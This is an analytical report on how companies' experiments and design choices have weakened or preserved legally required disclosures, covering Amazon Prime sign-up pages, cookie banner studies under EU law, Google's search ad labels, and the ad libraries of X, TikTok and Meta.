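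Other companies could conclude that they should write less down. According to the complaint, an Amazon vice president scolded a program manager for discussing the subject in a widely shared email, and added that marking it "privileged and confidential" did little. During the lawsuit, Amazon withheld many documents as privileged, then withdrew almost all of those claims and handed over nearly 70,000 documents shortly before the deadline. Judge Chun called this conduct "tantamount to bad faith".

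A company could go further and never ask customers what they understood. It would then have no embarrassing survey results, but also no way to tell if its notice had stopped working. This offers limited legal protection, because a court can infer that the company knew what a reasonable company would have known. Still, a company with no test records is harder to sue than one with hundreds of pages of them, so the law gives companies some advantage for not testing.

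### Who weakened the page?

The records are much stronger evidence that Amazon kept a weak page than that testing created it. The FTC's case on enrollment goes back to 2014, and the clarity efforts it describes began in 2018, when the page already had a vague button and an easily missed link. According to the complaint, the Prime team regularly tested new designs, but the unredacted parts do not describe how the page changed from one test to the next. An executive could have chosen the original wording without any experiment.

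One employee's message to Ghani fits the idea of gradual drift. "We congratulate when someone changes a headline color," the employee wrote. The employee's complaint was that nobody noticed the page does not tell customers what they are signing up for. This describes a team rewarded for small gains on a page whose main defect it did not measure. But the message is only one person's complaint, and it does not describe a sequence of tests in which the notice became weaker.

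People also made every important decision. The experiments measured how many sign-ups clearer terms would lose, and named Amazon executives then rejected the clearer page in 2018 and 2019, accepted it in the summer of 2020, and reversed that decision in December. A bandit algorithm set to maximize sign-ups would have returned to the vague page without anyone deciding to. At Amazon, the metric influenced decisions through managers, who had to explain missed targets. They were free to choose the clearer page, but someone had to argue for it again each time, while the existing page stayed up by default.

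### Credit Karma and Google

Credit Karma, a personal finance company that shows its users offers for credit cards and loans, tested two ways of describing a person's chances of approval. The FTC alleged in 2022 that more people clicked on offers when the company called the offers "pre-approved" than when it said their odds were "excellent". Credit Karma used the stronger wording, although for many of these offers lenders turned down almost a third of the people who applied. It agreed to pay $3 million.

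As in the Amazon case, the FTC used the experiment to argue that the company knew the effect of its wording. But no law required Credit Karma to tell people their odds, and the FTC's case concerned a false claim, which is illegal whether or not disclosure is required. The case shows that a misleading phrase can outperform a more accurate one in an A/B test, and that a company may keep using the phrase after learning why it works.

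Arizona's attorney general sued Google in 2020 over how it collected Android users' locations. The state alleged that more people turned off location when Google made the switch easier to reach, and that Google treated the increase as a problem. Google settled in 2022 for $85 million. The state sued under a general consumer fraud law, which did not require a location switch or specify its placement.

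Ticketmaster's 2023 test of a more prominent switch for full prices also came before the federal rule that made such prices mandatory. Among these companies, only Amazon was testing terms that a specific disclosure law already required it to show. The other cases suggest that clearer information can lower a company's metrics, but they provide less evidence about whether a legal mandate protects a notice once testing begins.

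Lawsuits also expose records from a biased sample of companies. The FTC looks for strong cases, and customers complain most about the worst pages. A company that kept clearer terms after a test showed they reduced sign-ups by 1% would give a regulator no reason to investigate, so its records would stay private. The tests that companies publish voluntarily, such as those at Blinkist and Duolingo, are biased in the other direction. Neither group can show how often clearer terms perform worse in tests, or how often managers keep them anyway.

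## Have cookie banners been optimized to weaken consent?

Court records show what companies learned from their tests, but only for the few that a regulator chose to sue. Cookie banners can be studied more broadly, because about two-thirds of European websites show one and researchers can take screenshots of thousands of them without asking permission. Several teams have also run experiments on how a banner's design changes people's answers.

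### Valid consent and the consent rate

Two European laws apply to the banner. The ePrivacy Directive requires a website to get consent before it stores or reads tracking data on a visitor's device, unless the service can't work without that data. Under the GDPR, this consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The site must ask in clear and plain language, and visitors must be able to withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it.

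Neither law describes a banner, and regulators disagree about the details. *Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either* (Kancherla, Santos and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of withdrawing consent. The Dutch authority recommends only that visitors can reach the option to withdraw on the same website, while German authorities object to making them search a privacy policy for it. Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which represents all the national authorities, are not legally binding. Companies therefore have many designs to choose from and cannot always be sure which are legal.

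Websites that carry advertising benefit from a high consent rate because tracking data lets them sell advertisers access to specific kinds of people. In Europe, silence does not count as consent, so a visitor who ignores the banner is no more useful to the site than one who refuses. A site can raise its consent rate by getting more visitors to answer or by getting more of those who answer to agree.

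### Banner tests for sale

Consent management platforms openly sell help with optimizing cookie banners. OneTrust's *Test for Success* (2021) advises customers to vary a banner's colors, button text and position, keep the versions with the highest consent rates, and test those again. It recommends testing throughout the year and tells customers to keep their variations "within your jurisdiction's guidelines". This is close to optimizing under a disclosure law, with the consent rate as the target metric and the law as the minimum standard.

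OneTrust reports that the logistics company DHL saw a 40% rise in its opt-in rate after such a test. OneTrust doesn't give the number of visitors or the starting rate, so the rise could be from 10% to 14% or from 50% to 70%. The winning banner was left-aligned and displayed its full text, which doesn't sound like a weaker notice. In May 2026, OneTrust was still promoting the subject with a webinar called "Engineering Consent: Shaping the 'Yes'".

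These offers, and the automated testing sold by consentmanager, show that companies can buy banner optimization. They don't show how many customers use it or which banners usually perform best in the tests.

### Hiding the reject button

Experiments give a better idea of which banner designs get more people to accept. Bielova's *Survey of academic studies measuring the effect of dark patterns* (2022), written while she worked at the French data protection authority (CNIL), compares ten of them. In one, Nouwens and colleagues (2020) showed banners to 40 people in the United States as they browsed. Participants accepted 55% of the time when the first page had a reject button beside the accept button, and 77% of the time when refusing required a second page. Most participants were university students who knew that the study was about tracking, so the exact percentages may not apply to other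 people.

A much larger study of real websites supports the same conclusion. *I Refuse if You Let Me* (Jha, Trevisan and colleagues, 2023) analyzed more than 4 million answers to banners that one consent management platform displayed on 434 sites. Until August 24, 2022, visitors could accept with one click but had to open a second window to refuse. The next day, the platform added a "Reject All" button for visitors from countries covered by the GDPR. The share of these visitors who refused at least some cookies rose from 3.49% to 20.56%. Refusals stayed at a few percent in other countries, where visitors still saw the old banner, so a general change in attitudes is unlikely to explain the increase.

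Only 71,640 of the 4 million answers came from GDPR countries, and about 93% came from Latin America, so the European result is less solid than the total makes it look. Websites also joined the platform during the study, so the set of sites differed before and after the change. The platform did not record people who ignored the banner. Still, refusals rose in every GDPR country with enough data, from about 3.5-fold in Britain and Germany to more than sevenfold in Portugal.

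In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) randomized the banners to avoid comparing different periods. 563 Americans installed a browser extension that showed one of six designs on each new site and, where it could, applied the person's choice to the site's own settings. Participants first visited 20 assigned websites and then browsed as usual for a week. When the banner's first page offered every option, they rejected all cookies on 24% of the assigned sites and 14% of the sites they chose themselves. Hiding the reject option behind a settings button lowered those rates by 17.8 and 9.4 percentage points.

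On the assigned sites, fewer than half of the lost refusals became full acceptances. In the other cases, participants closed the banner or chose individual categories of cookies. Closing the banner usually counts as acceptance on American sites, but 52.2% of participants believed it meant refusal. The acceptance rate therefore understates how much data websites gained by hiding the button.

Color and order had much smaller effects. Putting "accept" first, or graying out the alternatives as well, raised acceptance by less than four points. Most users also accepted on the neutral design (65% on the assigned sites and 61% in ordinary browsing), so a high consent rate alone does not indicate manipulation.

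A website could detect effects of this size quickly. In ordinary browsing, hiding the reject option raised acceptance by 5.4 percentage points from 61%. The sample-size formula used for the photo-storage page gives about 1,300 visitors per banner to detect that rise, and about 4,000 to detect the 3.1-point gain from the grayed-out design. A site with 2,000 visitors a day could run either test in less than a week. The photo-storage company needed 360,000 visitors per page to detect the gain from its first redesign.

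### Habit and misunderstanding

Bielova warns regulators against applying one study's percentages to another setting. On neutral banners, acceptance ranged from 53% in a Spanish laboratory to about 72% on real websites in Germany and Denmark. She suggests that people who have spent years with banners that make refusal difficult may now accept out of habit, even when refusing is easy.

Part of her evidence is a British study by Graßl and colleagues. People who saw a series of banners designed to encourage acceptance accepted 93.8% of the time, compared with 53.2% in a second experiment with banners designed to encourage refusal. Both numbers are averages over all the banners in each experiment, including the manipulative ones, so the designs must explain some of the gap. The study can't show how much of it is due to habit.

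If habit matters, tests on a single site will miss part of the harm. Suppose a news site hides its reject button and its readers learn to click "accept" without looking. They then do the same on a shopping site with a fair banner. The shopping site's tests will show that a reject button barely lowers its consent rate, and the news site's tests will not measure the effect on consent at other sites.

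Few people read the text of a banner. Bielova also describes a survey of 627 visitors to a German-language shop, in which only 7% said they always read it and 56.7% agreed that they clicked the most prominent button to close the banner quickly. In the Spanish experiment, telling people they could continue browsing without accepting made no difference to their choices. Jha and colleagues had records of clicks on both the cookie policy and the privacy policy for roughly one million answers, and only 0.24% of those answers came from people who had opened either policy.

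Optimization is a poor explanation for the difficult wording of cookie banners. Bećirović, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Senseful Consense*, analyzed banner texts from 200 websites and found that, by standard readability formulas, they required the reading ability of a college graduate. Simpler descriptions of the same purposes lowered this to a seventh-grade level. But people rarely read banners, just as they rarely read license agreements, so testing would give companies no reason to choose the harder version. Legal drafting and technical habit are more likely causes.

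### A British jobs website

Teaching Vacancies, a British government service that lists school jobs, tested its cookie banners on 254,756 users. The team wanted consent for analytics cookies, which help it see how people use the site. According to its report, *A/B test*, the team hypothesized that a more "intrusive" banner would raise opt-ins without driving people away or reducing their use of the service.

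The government's standard banner had a button for rejecting cookies, while the service's older banner put refusal behind a link. In the second round of tests, 33% of people who stayed on the site accepted cookies on the standard banner, compared with 26% on the older one. The team suspected that more people accepted on the standard banner because it took up more of a phone's screen. Keeping the banner in view while people scrolled raised acceptance to 53%, and moving it to the bottom of the screen raised acceptance to 68%.

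Refusals rose too, from 2.6% on the standard banner to 6.5% on the final design. Among people who clicked either button, the share who accepted was almost the same, at about 93% and 91%. The new position therefore increased consent by getting more people to answer.

A full-screen box that people had to answer before seeing the site had the highest acceptance rate, at 98%. The team decided against it, partly because limited evidence suggested that the box discouraged people from making a considered choice, but a bandit algorithm set to maximize the consent rate would have kept it.

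The tests made this notice more prominent, whereas tests on the hypothetical photo-storage page made the price less prominent. The incentives differ because a seller loses customers who notice the price, while a European website loses data when people don't notice the banner. Consistent with this incentive, Grossman and colleagues found that banner buttons stand out more on European sites than on others. Optimizing a cookie banner therefore threatens the option to refuse more than the visibility of the notice as a whole.

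### Rulings, fines and replacement designs

Surveys collected by Grossman and colleagues show that refusing cookies has become easier over the years. It would have become harder if testing had steadily weakened the option to refuse without interference. The percentages in the table are shares of the banners in each sample, as seen from within Europe.

| Year of data | Sample | Accept and reject buttons on first page | Options selected in advance |
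|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,000 European | 3.2% | Not measured |
| 2019 | 680 European | 11.8% | 56.2% |
| 2020 | 17,737 European | 8% | Not measured |
| 2021 | 389 German sites | 15.3% | Not measured |
| 2022 | The same 389 sites | 47.8% | Not measured |
| 2022 | 10,127 from various regions | 32.4% | 1.9% |
| 2024 | 1,009 European | 60.6% | 1.3% |

The samples differ in popularity and country, so small differences between rows mean little. The two largest changes followed legal action. The EU's highest court ruled in *Planet49* (2019) that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent, and by 2022 such boxes had almost disappeared.

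Reject buttons spread after the CNIL fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. The CNIL decided on the fines in December 2021 and announced them in January 2022. Jha and colleagues cite these fines as the reason their platform's banners have a reject button. For the 389 German sites, the evidence that the fines led to more reject buttons is mostly timing, since the CNIL is a French authority.

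Another way of discouraging refusal, the "cookie paywall", became more common. It makes visitors either accept tracking or pay. An early study found cookie paywalls on 0.7% of 2,800 websites, and by December 2024, Grossman and colleagues found them on 6.3% of European sites. *When the Abyss Looks Back* (Singh, Jin and Kim, 2026) shows one from the German television magazine *Hörzu*. Readers could pay €4 or let as many as 207 other companies profile them. Singh and colleagues consider such offers coercive, but Grossman and colleagues class them as probably legal because most national authorities accept them if the price is fair.

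The rules also permit eye-catching accept buttons, which Grossman and colleagues found on 38% of compliant banners. Judging by the American experiment, these buttons raise acceptance by a few percentage points at most, much less than hiding the reject button did. Regulators therefore seem to have removed the more effective design and left a weaker one in use.

Some companies also change the banner depending on the visitor's location. Grossman and colleagues visited 1,003 European websites from both Paris and New York. On 139 of them, the New York visitor saw a different kind of banner or, in 115 cases, none. The GDPR covers both visitors, so these companies may expect regulators to be less concerned about how they treat Americans.

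### Withdrawals and refusals that don't work

Visitors who accept cookies should be able to withdraw consent later, but many websites make this hard. In spring 2024, Kancherla and colleagues tried to withdraw consent on 158 of the world's most visited sites. On 35, the option was inside a privacy or cookie policy. Another 32 sent visitors elsewhere, such as to browser settings or an email address. Advertising or analytics cookies remained after withdrawal on 69 of the 120 sites where the researchers could check cookies.

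Kancherla and colleagues also examined 281 websites that used consent platforms, 56 of them from the same group of popular sites. Of the 281 sites, 101 notified outside companies when a visitor gave consent but not when the visitor withdrew it. Visitors can't see this failure, so it doesn't affect the consent rate, and no test of banners could have selected it. Careless programming is a better explanation, perhaps combined with a lack of interest in a feature that earns nothing.

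Consent platforms may even make it easier to withdraw consent. In the sample of popular sites, 77% of those with a detected platform let visitors reach the withdrawal option in at most one step, compared with 30.5% of those without one. Many sites in the second group showed no banner, probably because they were based outside Europe, so the platforms may not account for the whole difference.

Singh and colleagues used an automated system called UMBRA to look for similar problems. They crawled 14,000 websites in 2025 and found 1,960 banners, 838 of them on European sites. UMBRA found no way to withdraw consent on 43% of the European banners, and it rated withdrawal as hard on 57% of the rest. Refusing took more clicks than accepting on 61% of European banners, and on 23% the site set cookies even after the user refused. About 8% charged users for refusing.

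Several of these numbers are probably too high. UMBRA counts withdrawal as hard if the first page doesn't mention the right to withdraw. The 61% figure also conflicts with the survey by Grossman and colleagues, who sorted screenshots by hand a few months earlier and found both buttons on the first page of 60.6% of European banners. UMBRA reports that no banner pushed refusal to a second page, which seems inconsistent with its own count of additional clicks. Singh and colleagues published accuracy scores for most of the newer designs, but not for the older one of pushing refusal to a second page.

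### Tests, templates and legal advice

Cookie banners have changed much as they would if companies were optimizing them for acceptance under a changing law. When a court or regulator rules out a design, companies drop it, and permitted ways of encouraging acceptance spread. But the same pattern could arise without any testing if lawyers advised on the legal minimum and designers applied the usual tricks.

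That rival explanation is stronger for cookie banners than for faint price notices. A shop needs an experiment to detect a 2% gain from dimming a price. But if hiding a reject button cuts refusals from about 21% to 3%, a company can see the drop in its weekly totals, and it could have guessed beforehand that refusals would fall. A design with such a large effect can spread by imitation alone.

When websites share a banner template, one design decision can also look like hundreds of separate ones. The platform that Jha and colleagues studied changed its banner for all visitors from GDPR countries in a single update. Among the most popular websites, Singh and colleagues found 1,038 banners and detected OneTrust's software on 641 sites. A survey that counts each of those sites separately may mostly measure a few suppliers' defaults. A supplier could have chosen its default after extensive testing,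 or because a lawyer approved it.

Some survey results don't fit the idea that companies optimize every banner. On 48.2% of the compliant banners Grossman and colleagues measured, no button stood out clearly from the others, and on 7.6% the reject button was the most noticeable. These companies may have tested highlighting the accept button and found too little benefit, or may never have tried it.

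Researchers could look for banner tests directly. If a website split its visitors evenly between two designs, ten visits, each with a fresh browser, would have a 99.8% chance of showing both. Repeating the visits a month later would show which design the website had kept. None of the surveys described here did this.

The paired visits from Paris and New York put a rough limit on how many sites were testing different kinds of banner. Apart from the 115 sites that dropped the banner in New York, only 24 of the 1,003 showed the two visitors different kinds. An evenly split test would do so half of the time, so probably no more than about 50 sites were running one that month, even if location explains none of the differences. This comparison would not detect tests of button size, color or wording, and OneTrust recommends testing color and wording.

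Few studies follow the same site over time. The 389 German websites moved toward easier refusal. Singh and colleagues show four pairs of older and newer banners, each pair from one site. In one pair, the older banner had detailed options for refusing, while on the newer one refusing took more clicks than accepting. Four examples can't establish a trend, and screenshots don't show why a company changed its design.

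Judging by the experiments, a company that tested banners only for their consent rate would probably hide the reject button wherever the law allowed it. It remains unknown whether such tests led to the banners Europeans see. A consent platform could help answer that by publishing its customers' test results, including the banners that lost and the reasons for each launch.

### Proposed changes to EU law

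The law that limits these designs may soon change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to the GDPR, the ePrivacy cookie rules and other laws (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). On October 21, 2026, the Council of the EU announced that the member states' governments had agreed on their negotiating position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026).

Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the Council's text would require a website to wait four months after a refusal before asking again. This would limit repeated asking, a tactic that works without changing the banner's appearance. Suppose someone visits a site every week and has a 10% chance of accepting each time it asks. After 17 weeks, the chance that this person has accepted at least once is 83% if the site asks on every visit, but 10% if it can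 ask only once. Real people are more consistent, and some would refuse every time, but a site that wants consent still benefits from asking often.

The Council would also remove the consent requirement for some cookies, including those that measure contextual advertising, which companies match to a page's content instead of the visitor's history. Websites would not need to ask about those cookies, so they would have no reason to steer people's answers, but visitors would lose the chance to refuse them.

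In June, the Council deleted a proposal for browser signals that could have replaced many banners. *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) links the deletion to intensive lobbying. *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a coalition wants the proposal restored.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament will probably not settle its own position until February 2027 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*), and its political camps were still far apart in early October (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). The Parliament and the Council then have to agree on a single text, and the existing consent rules remain in force until they do.

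## What has happened to ad labels and ad transparency tools on large platforms?

A handful of platforms decide how most online advertising looks, whereas thousands of companies choose their own cookie banners. When Google changes the label beside its search ads, billions of people see the new version.

In the United States, the duty to label ads comes from the general ban on deceptive business practices, and no statute prescribes the word used on the label. FTC staff told search engines in 2002 that they could violate the ban by failing to set ads clearly apart from unpaid results. The European Union's Digital Services Act is more explicit. It requires online platforms to let users tell, clearly and in real time, that something is an advertisement, on whose behalf it appears and who paid for it.

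Search engines usually charge advertisers for each click, so they can earn money from people who mistake an ad for an ordinary result. *Advertising Disclosures* (Edelman and Gilchrist, 2012) raises the possibility that clearer labels would not reduce their revenue. Suppose 100 people click an ad, five of them buy, and each sale earns the advertiser $20. The advertiser can afford to pay $1 a click. If a clearer label puts off 25 people who would not have bought anything, the other 75 clicks still produce five sales. Each click is then worth $1.33 to the advertiser, and the search engine could still collect $100.

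An A/B test of the label would probably not show that recovery. Advertisers normally enter one bid for all users, so any increase in bids raises revenue in both groups. The group with the clearer label would still bring in about a quarter less than the other.

A field experiment in a restaurant-search app found little sign that ads resembling ordinary listings tricked anyone, which gives some support to the more hopeful view. People noticed the ads and later reached the restaurants through their unpaid listings. But diners can easily check a menu before they commit, and an investment offer is harder to check.

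### Google's label since 2007

The early part of this timeline comes mostly from Search Engine Land's *A visual history of Google ad labeling in search results*.

| Date | How Google marked text ads |
|---|---|
| 2007–2013 | Tinted background, usually yellow, with the heading "Sponsored links" (from November 2010, "Ads") |
| 2014 | No tint; a small yellow "Ad" box beside each ad |
| 2016 | The box turns green, like the web address next to it |
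| 2017 | Green letters on white with a thin green border |
| 2019 on phones, January 2020 on desktops | Black "Ad" without a border; the web address is black too |
| 2022 | "Sponsored" instead of "Ad" |
| October 2025 | One larger "Sponsored results" label for a group of ads, which stays in view as people scroll |

Until 2025, most of these changes made ads look more like the results around them. Google's "Ads" was a plainer term than "Sponsored links", but Edelman and Gilchrist measured the new label at 160 square pixels, compared with 616 for the old one. Google also put the new label in a corner, away from the ads.

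In June 2013, the FTC wrote to seven general search engines, including Google, and 17 specialized ones about how they labeled ads. According to Search Engine Land's *FTC Updates Search Engine Ad Disclosure Guidelines After “Decline In Compliance”*, FTC staff had seen companies follow the 2002 guidance at first but comply less over time, and some background tints had become so pale that consumers might not see them. The letter recommended more prominent shading, a prominent border, or both, along with a text label above the ads or in their upper left corner.

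By the end of that year, Google was removing the shading altogether. The new yellow box marked each ad individually, but it was much smaller when Google introduced it worldwide in 2014 than in the first tests. None of this was clearly illegal. Mary Engle, an FTC official, told Search Engine Land that the guidance consisted of general recommendations, and that the agency would have to prove deception in any lawsuit.

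Google has explained several of the redesigns as ways to make the page easier to use. Sundeep Jain, who oversaw its text ads, said in 2016 that the green label reduced the number of colors on the page and brought "more harmony". A company statement in Search Engine Roundtable's *It's Official* (2016) cited "positive feedback from users and advertisers". Google reported that most users in its tests of the 2019 design found websites easier to identify, and more than two-thirds found the results quicker to scan.

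These statements show that Google tested its labels. However, its published findings cover how easily people read the page. They do not cover how many people could identify the ads or how often they clicked on them. A page can become easier to scan because the ads no longer stand out.

Google could measure the effect on clicks very precisely. If people click an ad on 5% of searches, detecting a relative change of 1% would take about 3 million searches per variant, according to the sample-size formula used for the photo-storage page. Google could collect those in well under a day.

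### Clicks after the 2019 and 2020 redesigns

Outsiders can compare ad clicks before and after a redesign, but the results for the black label conflict. Digiday's *Google’s latest search results change further blurs what’s an ad* reports figures from the advertising agency NordicClick for four clients. In the week after the desktop change of January 2020, the share of people who clicked on the clients' desktop ads rose by 4% to 10.5%. Clicks on their phone ads, which had not just been redesigned, fell slightly, so a general rise in interest probably doesn't explain the increase.

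When the black label reached phones in May 2019, two of three NordicClick clients saw increases of 17% to 18%. But David Ogletree, who runs a training company for advertisers, found hardly any change among his 50 clients after either redesign, and another agency saw no noticeable effect. NordicClick's figures cover only a few companies, for one week before and one week after each change. That is too little data to outweigh Ogletree's result, so a large average increase looks unlikely.

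Bill Hartzer, a search consultant, gave his own website an icon that read "Ad", and Google displayed it beside his unpaid listing. He says he got fewer clicks. People seem to have avoided the listing because they took it for an advertisement, though he tested only one site for a few days.

The desktop version provoked a public backlash that the phone version had not, and Google began trying other designs within days. Search Engine Land's *Google to experiment with more desktop search changes* notes that the complaints came from both ordinary users and people in the search business. Public criticism acted as a check on the design that the company's published test results had not provided.

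Google replaced the "Ad" label in Search with "Sponsored" in 2022. In *Helping you easily identify information sources in Search*, it described the change as part of making sure that ads are clearly labeled. In October 2025, after tests that began in May, it introduced a single label for each group of ads. Google says this label is larger and makes clear which results are sponsored. A new button lets people collapse the ads. Google says its tests showed that the design helps people navigate the top of the page.

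Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Officially Launches Grouped Ad Label For Search Ads* (2025) suggests that Google grouped the ads under one label to get more clicks, many of them from confused people. Users have to scroll past all the ads to reach the "hide" button, and the shared heading leaves each ad without its own label. But a heading that stays on the screen is harder to miss than a label that scrolls away. Without Google's click data, outsiders can't tell which effect is larger. The design may not be final, since SEO Day's *Google retests sticky sponsored results* describes a later test with a smaller label.

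The search label's design changes were tested internally, but the click results are unpublished and the few outside measurements are rough. The label's long decline in contrast is consistent with optimization for ad clicks, but also with a taste for plain pages that spread across the whole industry in the same years.

### Experiments on label wording

Edelman and Gilchrist had no company data, so they built a browser window that altered search pages as people used them. They asked participants to find three websites that sold an inflatable mattress and then look up treatments for leukemia. Some participants saw the usual "Sponsored links" label, others saw "Ads", and others saw "Paid Advertisements", wording the FTC had obtained in earlier cases in other media.

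The main result is that the label "Paid Advertisements" reduced ad clicks by 25% compared with "Sponsored links" and by 27% compared with "Ads". Both figures depend heavily on statistical adjustments for age, education, income and other traits. Before adjustment, participants clicked an average of 2.31 ads with "Sponsored links", 1.99 with "Ads" and 1.90 with "Paid Advertisements", so the reductions were 18% and 4%.

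The researchers' choice of whom to exclude also favors the clearer label. They dropped people who clicked on more than 16 links, which removed 13 participants from the "Paid Advertisements" group but only 3 from the "Sponsored links" group. Heavy clickers probably click on more ads too, so excluding them lowered the "Paid Advertisements" group's average by more. With 449 participants left, the experiment is reasonable evidence that the wording matters, but poor evidence of the size of its effect.

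In the experiment, people who saw "Paid Advertisements" reported more accurately how many ads they had clicked, so the label seems to have helped them recognize ads as well as discouraging clicks. Ad clicks fell most among people without college degrees and those with little experience online. The experiment found no reliable difference between "Sponsored links" and "Ads", the label Google switched to in 2010.

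A later FTC staff study made ad labels darker, moved them and replaced terms such as "Sponsored" with "Ad". According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2018), a law firm, these changes together raised the share of participants who recognized the advertising by 21 percentage points, with similar effects for search ads and for ads that imitate articles. The study doesn't separate the effect of the wording from the effects of contrast and position, but Google's 2022 switch from "Ad" to "Sponsored" was the reverse of the wording change the FTC had tested.

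More recent work looks at ads inside the AI-written summaries that now appear above many search results. In an online experiment with 303 people, participants were less likely to recognize ads placed in these summaries, even with a disclosure. Those who failed to recognize the ad had stronger intentions to buy. A platform that optimized ad placement for sales would have a reason to put ads there, although the experiment did not measure actual purchases.

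### Half of searchers miss the ads

Lewandowski, Kerkmann and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Investigation on Search Engine Ad Disclosure*, showed Google result pages to a representative sample of 1,000 German users. Only a small percentage could reliably separate ads from unpaid results.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has surveyed people for years on whether they recognize ads in search results. In an early survey of 1,328 people, when ads carried a colored "Ad" box, 60% identified the top results as paid, according to ClickZ's *A majority of web users don't recognise ads in search results*. Only 49% chose that answer alone, without also calling them the best or most popular results. In Ofcom's *Adults’ Media Use and Attitudes Report 2025*, 51% could identify sponsored links, with 59% of people over 65 and 37% of those aged 16 to 24 able to do so. The next year's result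 was 52%, according to Price (2026) in *Media audiences are engaged, but selective and skeptical*.

Recognition has barely changed through several redesigns if the recent figures count only people who chose the right answer alone, or has fallen by about eight points if they count everyone who chose it. Either way, a decade of practice and testing hasn't made search ads much easier to spot. People also overestimate their ability to spot them. In the latest survey, which covered 7,533 adults, 81% were confident that they could recognize advertising (Ofcom, *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles*, 2026).

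A flat ad recognition rate is weak evidence about optimization, because a company that wanted to hide its ads and one that never measured recognition could both have the same flat rate.

### Labels in feeds and on political ads

On social networks, ads appear between friends' posts and have the same format. An eye-tracking experiment with 177 people compared two disclaimers that Facebook had used on personalized product ads with a third that the researchers designed. Most participants never looked directly at the disclaimer, whichever version they saw. But they were less likely to recognize the ad or remember the disclaimer when its wording and size made it less prominent.

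Label prominence did not change how intrusive or acceptable people found the ads, so a clearer label might lose the platform little goodwill. The experiment did not measure the effect on clicks. The evidence on feed labels is therefore limited to design changes that affected whether people recognized ads, and no internal platform test of them is known.

Political ads carry more information than other ads. Foreign groups bought political ads on Facebook during the 2016 American election, and in 2018 the company began requiring political advertisers to provide an identity document and a confirmed U.S. address. It also added a label showing users who the advertiser was. The label appears only if the advertiser declares that the ad is political or Facebook detects that it is.

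Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022) audited 33.8 million ads and found that Facebook was poor at detecting undeclared political ads. Among ads that advertisers had not declared as political, Facebook missed 61% more political ads worldwide than it caught, and 55% of those it flagged in the United States were not political. Optimization for revenue doesn't explain this pattern well, since wrongly blocking a shop's ad also loses money. A simpler explanation is that the classifier works badly, especially outside the United States.

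In October 2025, new EU rules began to require more detailed labels on political ads. Meta and Google called the requirements unworkable and stopped selling political ads in the EU rather than comply. They avoided the new labels by withdrawing the ads, not by using tests to make the labels less noticeable.

### Ad libraries at X and TikTok

Labels help the person looking at an ad, while researchers and regulators rely on ad libraries. The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to provide these libraries.

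On December 5, 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty for breaking the Digital Services Act. EU Reporter's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* lists three breaches, which involve the ad library, researchers' access to public data, and the blue checkmark beside "verified" accounts.

Of the three, the checkmark most resembles the weakened notices on checkout pages. X sells it without meaningfully checking who is behind the account, so it looks like proof of identity but no longer provides any. The Commission treated it as deceptive design that exposes people to scams. X had an obvious financial reason for the change, but it was a public decision about what to sell, and A/B testing isn't needed to explain it.

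X's ad library was opaque and unreliable, so researchers could not use it to look for threats, according to Pingen (2026) in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. The repairs X later promised suggest what the faults were. They include better search functions, faster responses and more information about the ads, according to CDE Almería's *La Comisión acepta el plan de acción de X*. Experiments on clicks seldom affect an ad library, so neglect or a wish to keep researchers out would explain these faults better than optimization for engagement. The public evidence isn't enough to tell those two explanations apart.

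The Commission accepted X's plan for the library and for data access in July 2026. X has six months to carry it out, under closer supervision than usual. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had found the plan inadequate overall, according to MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026). X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) reports that in September the U.S. Justice Department applied to support X and the Commission said it was ready to defend the fine.

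TikTok avoided a fine by making binding commitments after the Commission criticized its ad library in May 2025. It agreed to show each ad in full, as users saw it, including the links, and to update the library faster (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency*). The links matter because fraud is often on the page an ad leads to, while the ad itself looks harmless.

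### Meta and the searches that regulators run

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had a better ad library than X. Unlike Google's, it let anyone search all ads by keyword. This caused trouble for Meta because officials could search for "guaranteed profit" and confront the company with the results.

In 2024, Japanese regulators were angry about a flood of fraudulent investment ads and fake celebrity endorsements. According to Reuters (2025), which reviewed internal documents, Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Employees noticed that officials were using searches of the company's ad library as a "simple test" of how well it fought scams. Meta employees then identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to look for scam ads, ran those searches repeatedly, and deleted the fraudulent ads that came up, both from the library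 and from Meta's platforms.

The documents call the target "prevalence perception" and describe the aim as making problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". The team found fewer than 100 such ads in the last week of the effort, and none in the final four days. A prominent Japanese legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the verification rule.

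A hypothetical example shows how misleading such a search can be. Suppose a platform carries a million ads, of which 20,000 are scams, and the regulator's favorite search terms bring up 1,000 of the scams. If staff delete those 1,000, the regulator finds no scams, an apparent improvement of 100%, but the total number of scams has fallen by only 5%. Someone who drew 1,000 ads at random would still find about 19 scams.

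Meta's staff improved the inspector's own measure, a different number from the ones optimized in the checkout and cookie banner examples. This helped Meta avoid a regulation. Meta estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, or another $7.9 billion based on the previous year's revenue of $164.5 billion.

A regulator's search results are also easier to improve without helping anyone, because the company only has to know what the regulator will type, whereas raising sign-ups requires changing what real customers do. The searches gave a fair sample of scam ads until Meta began removing the ads they returned, which is a clear example of Goodhart's law.

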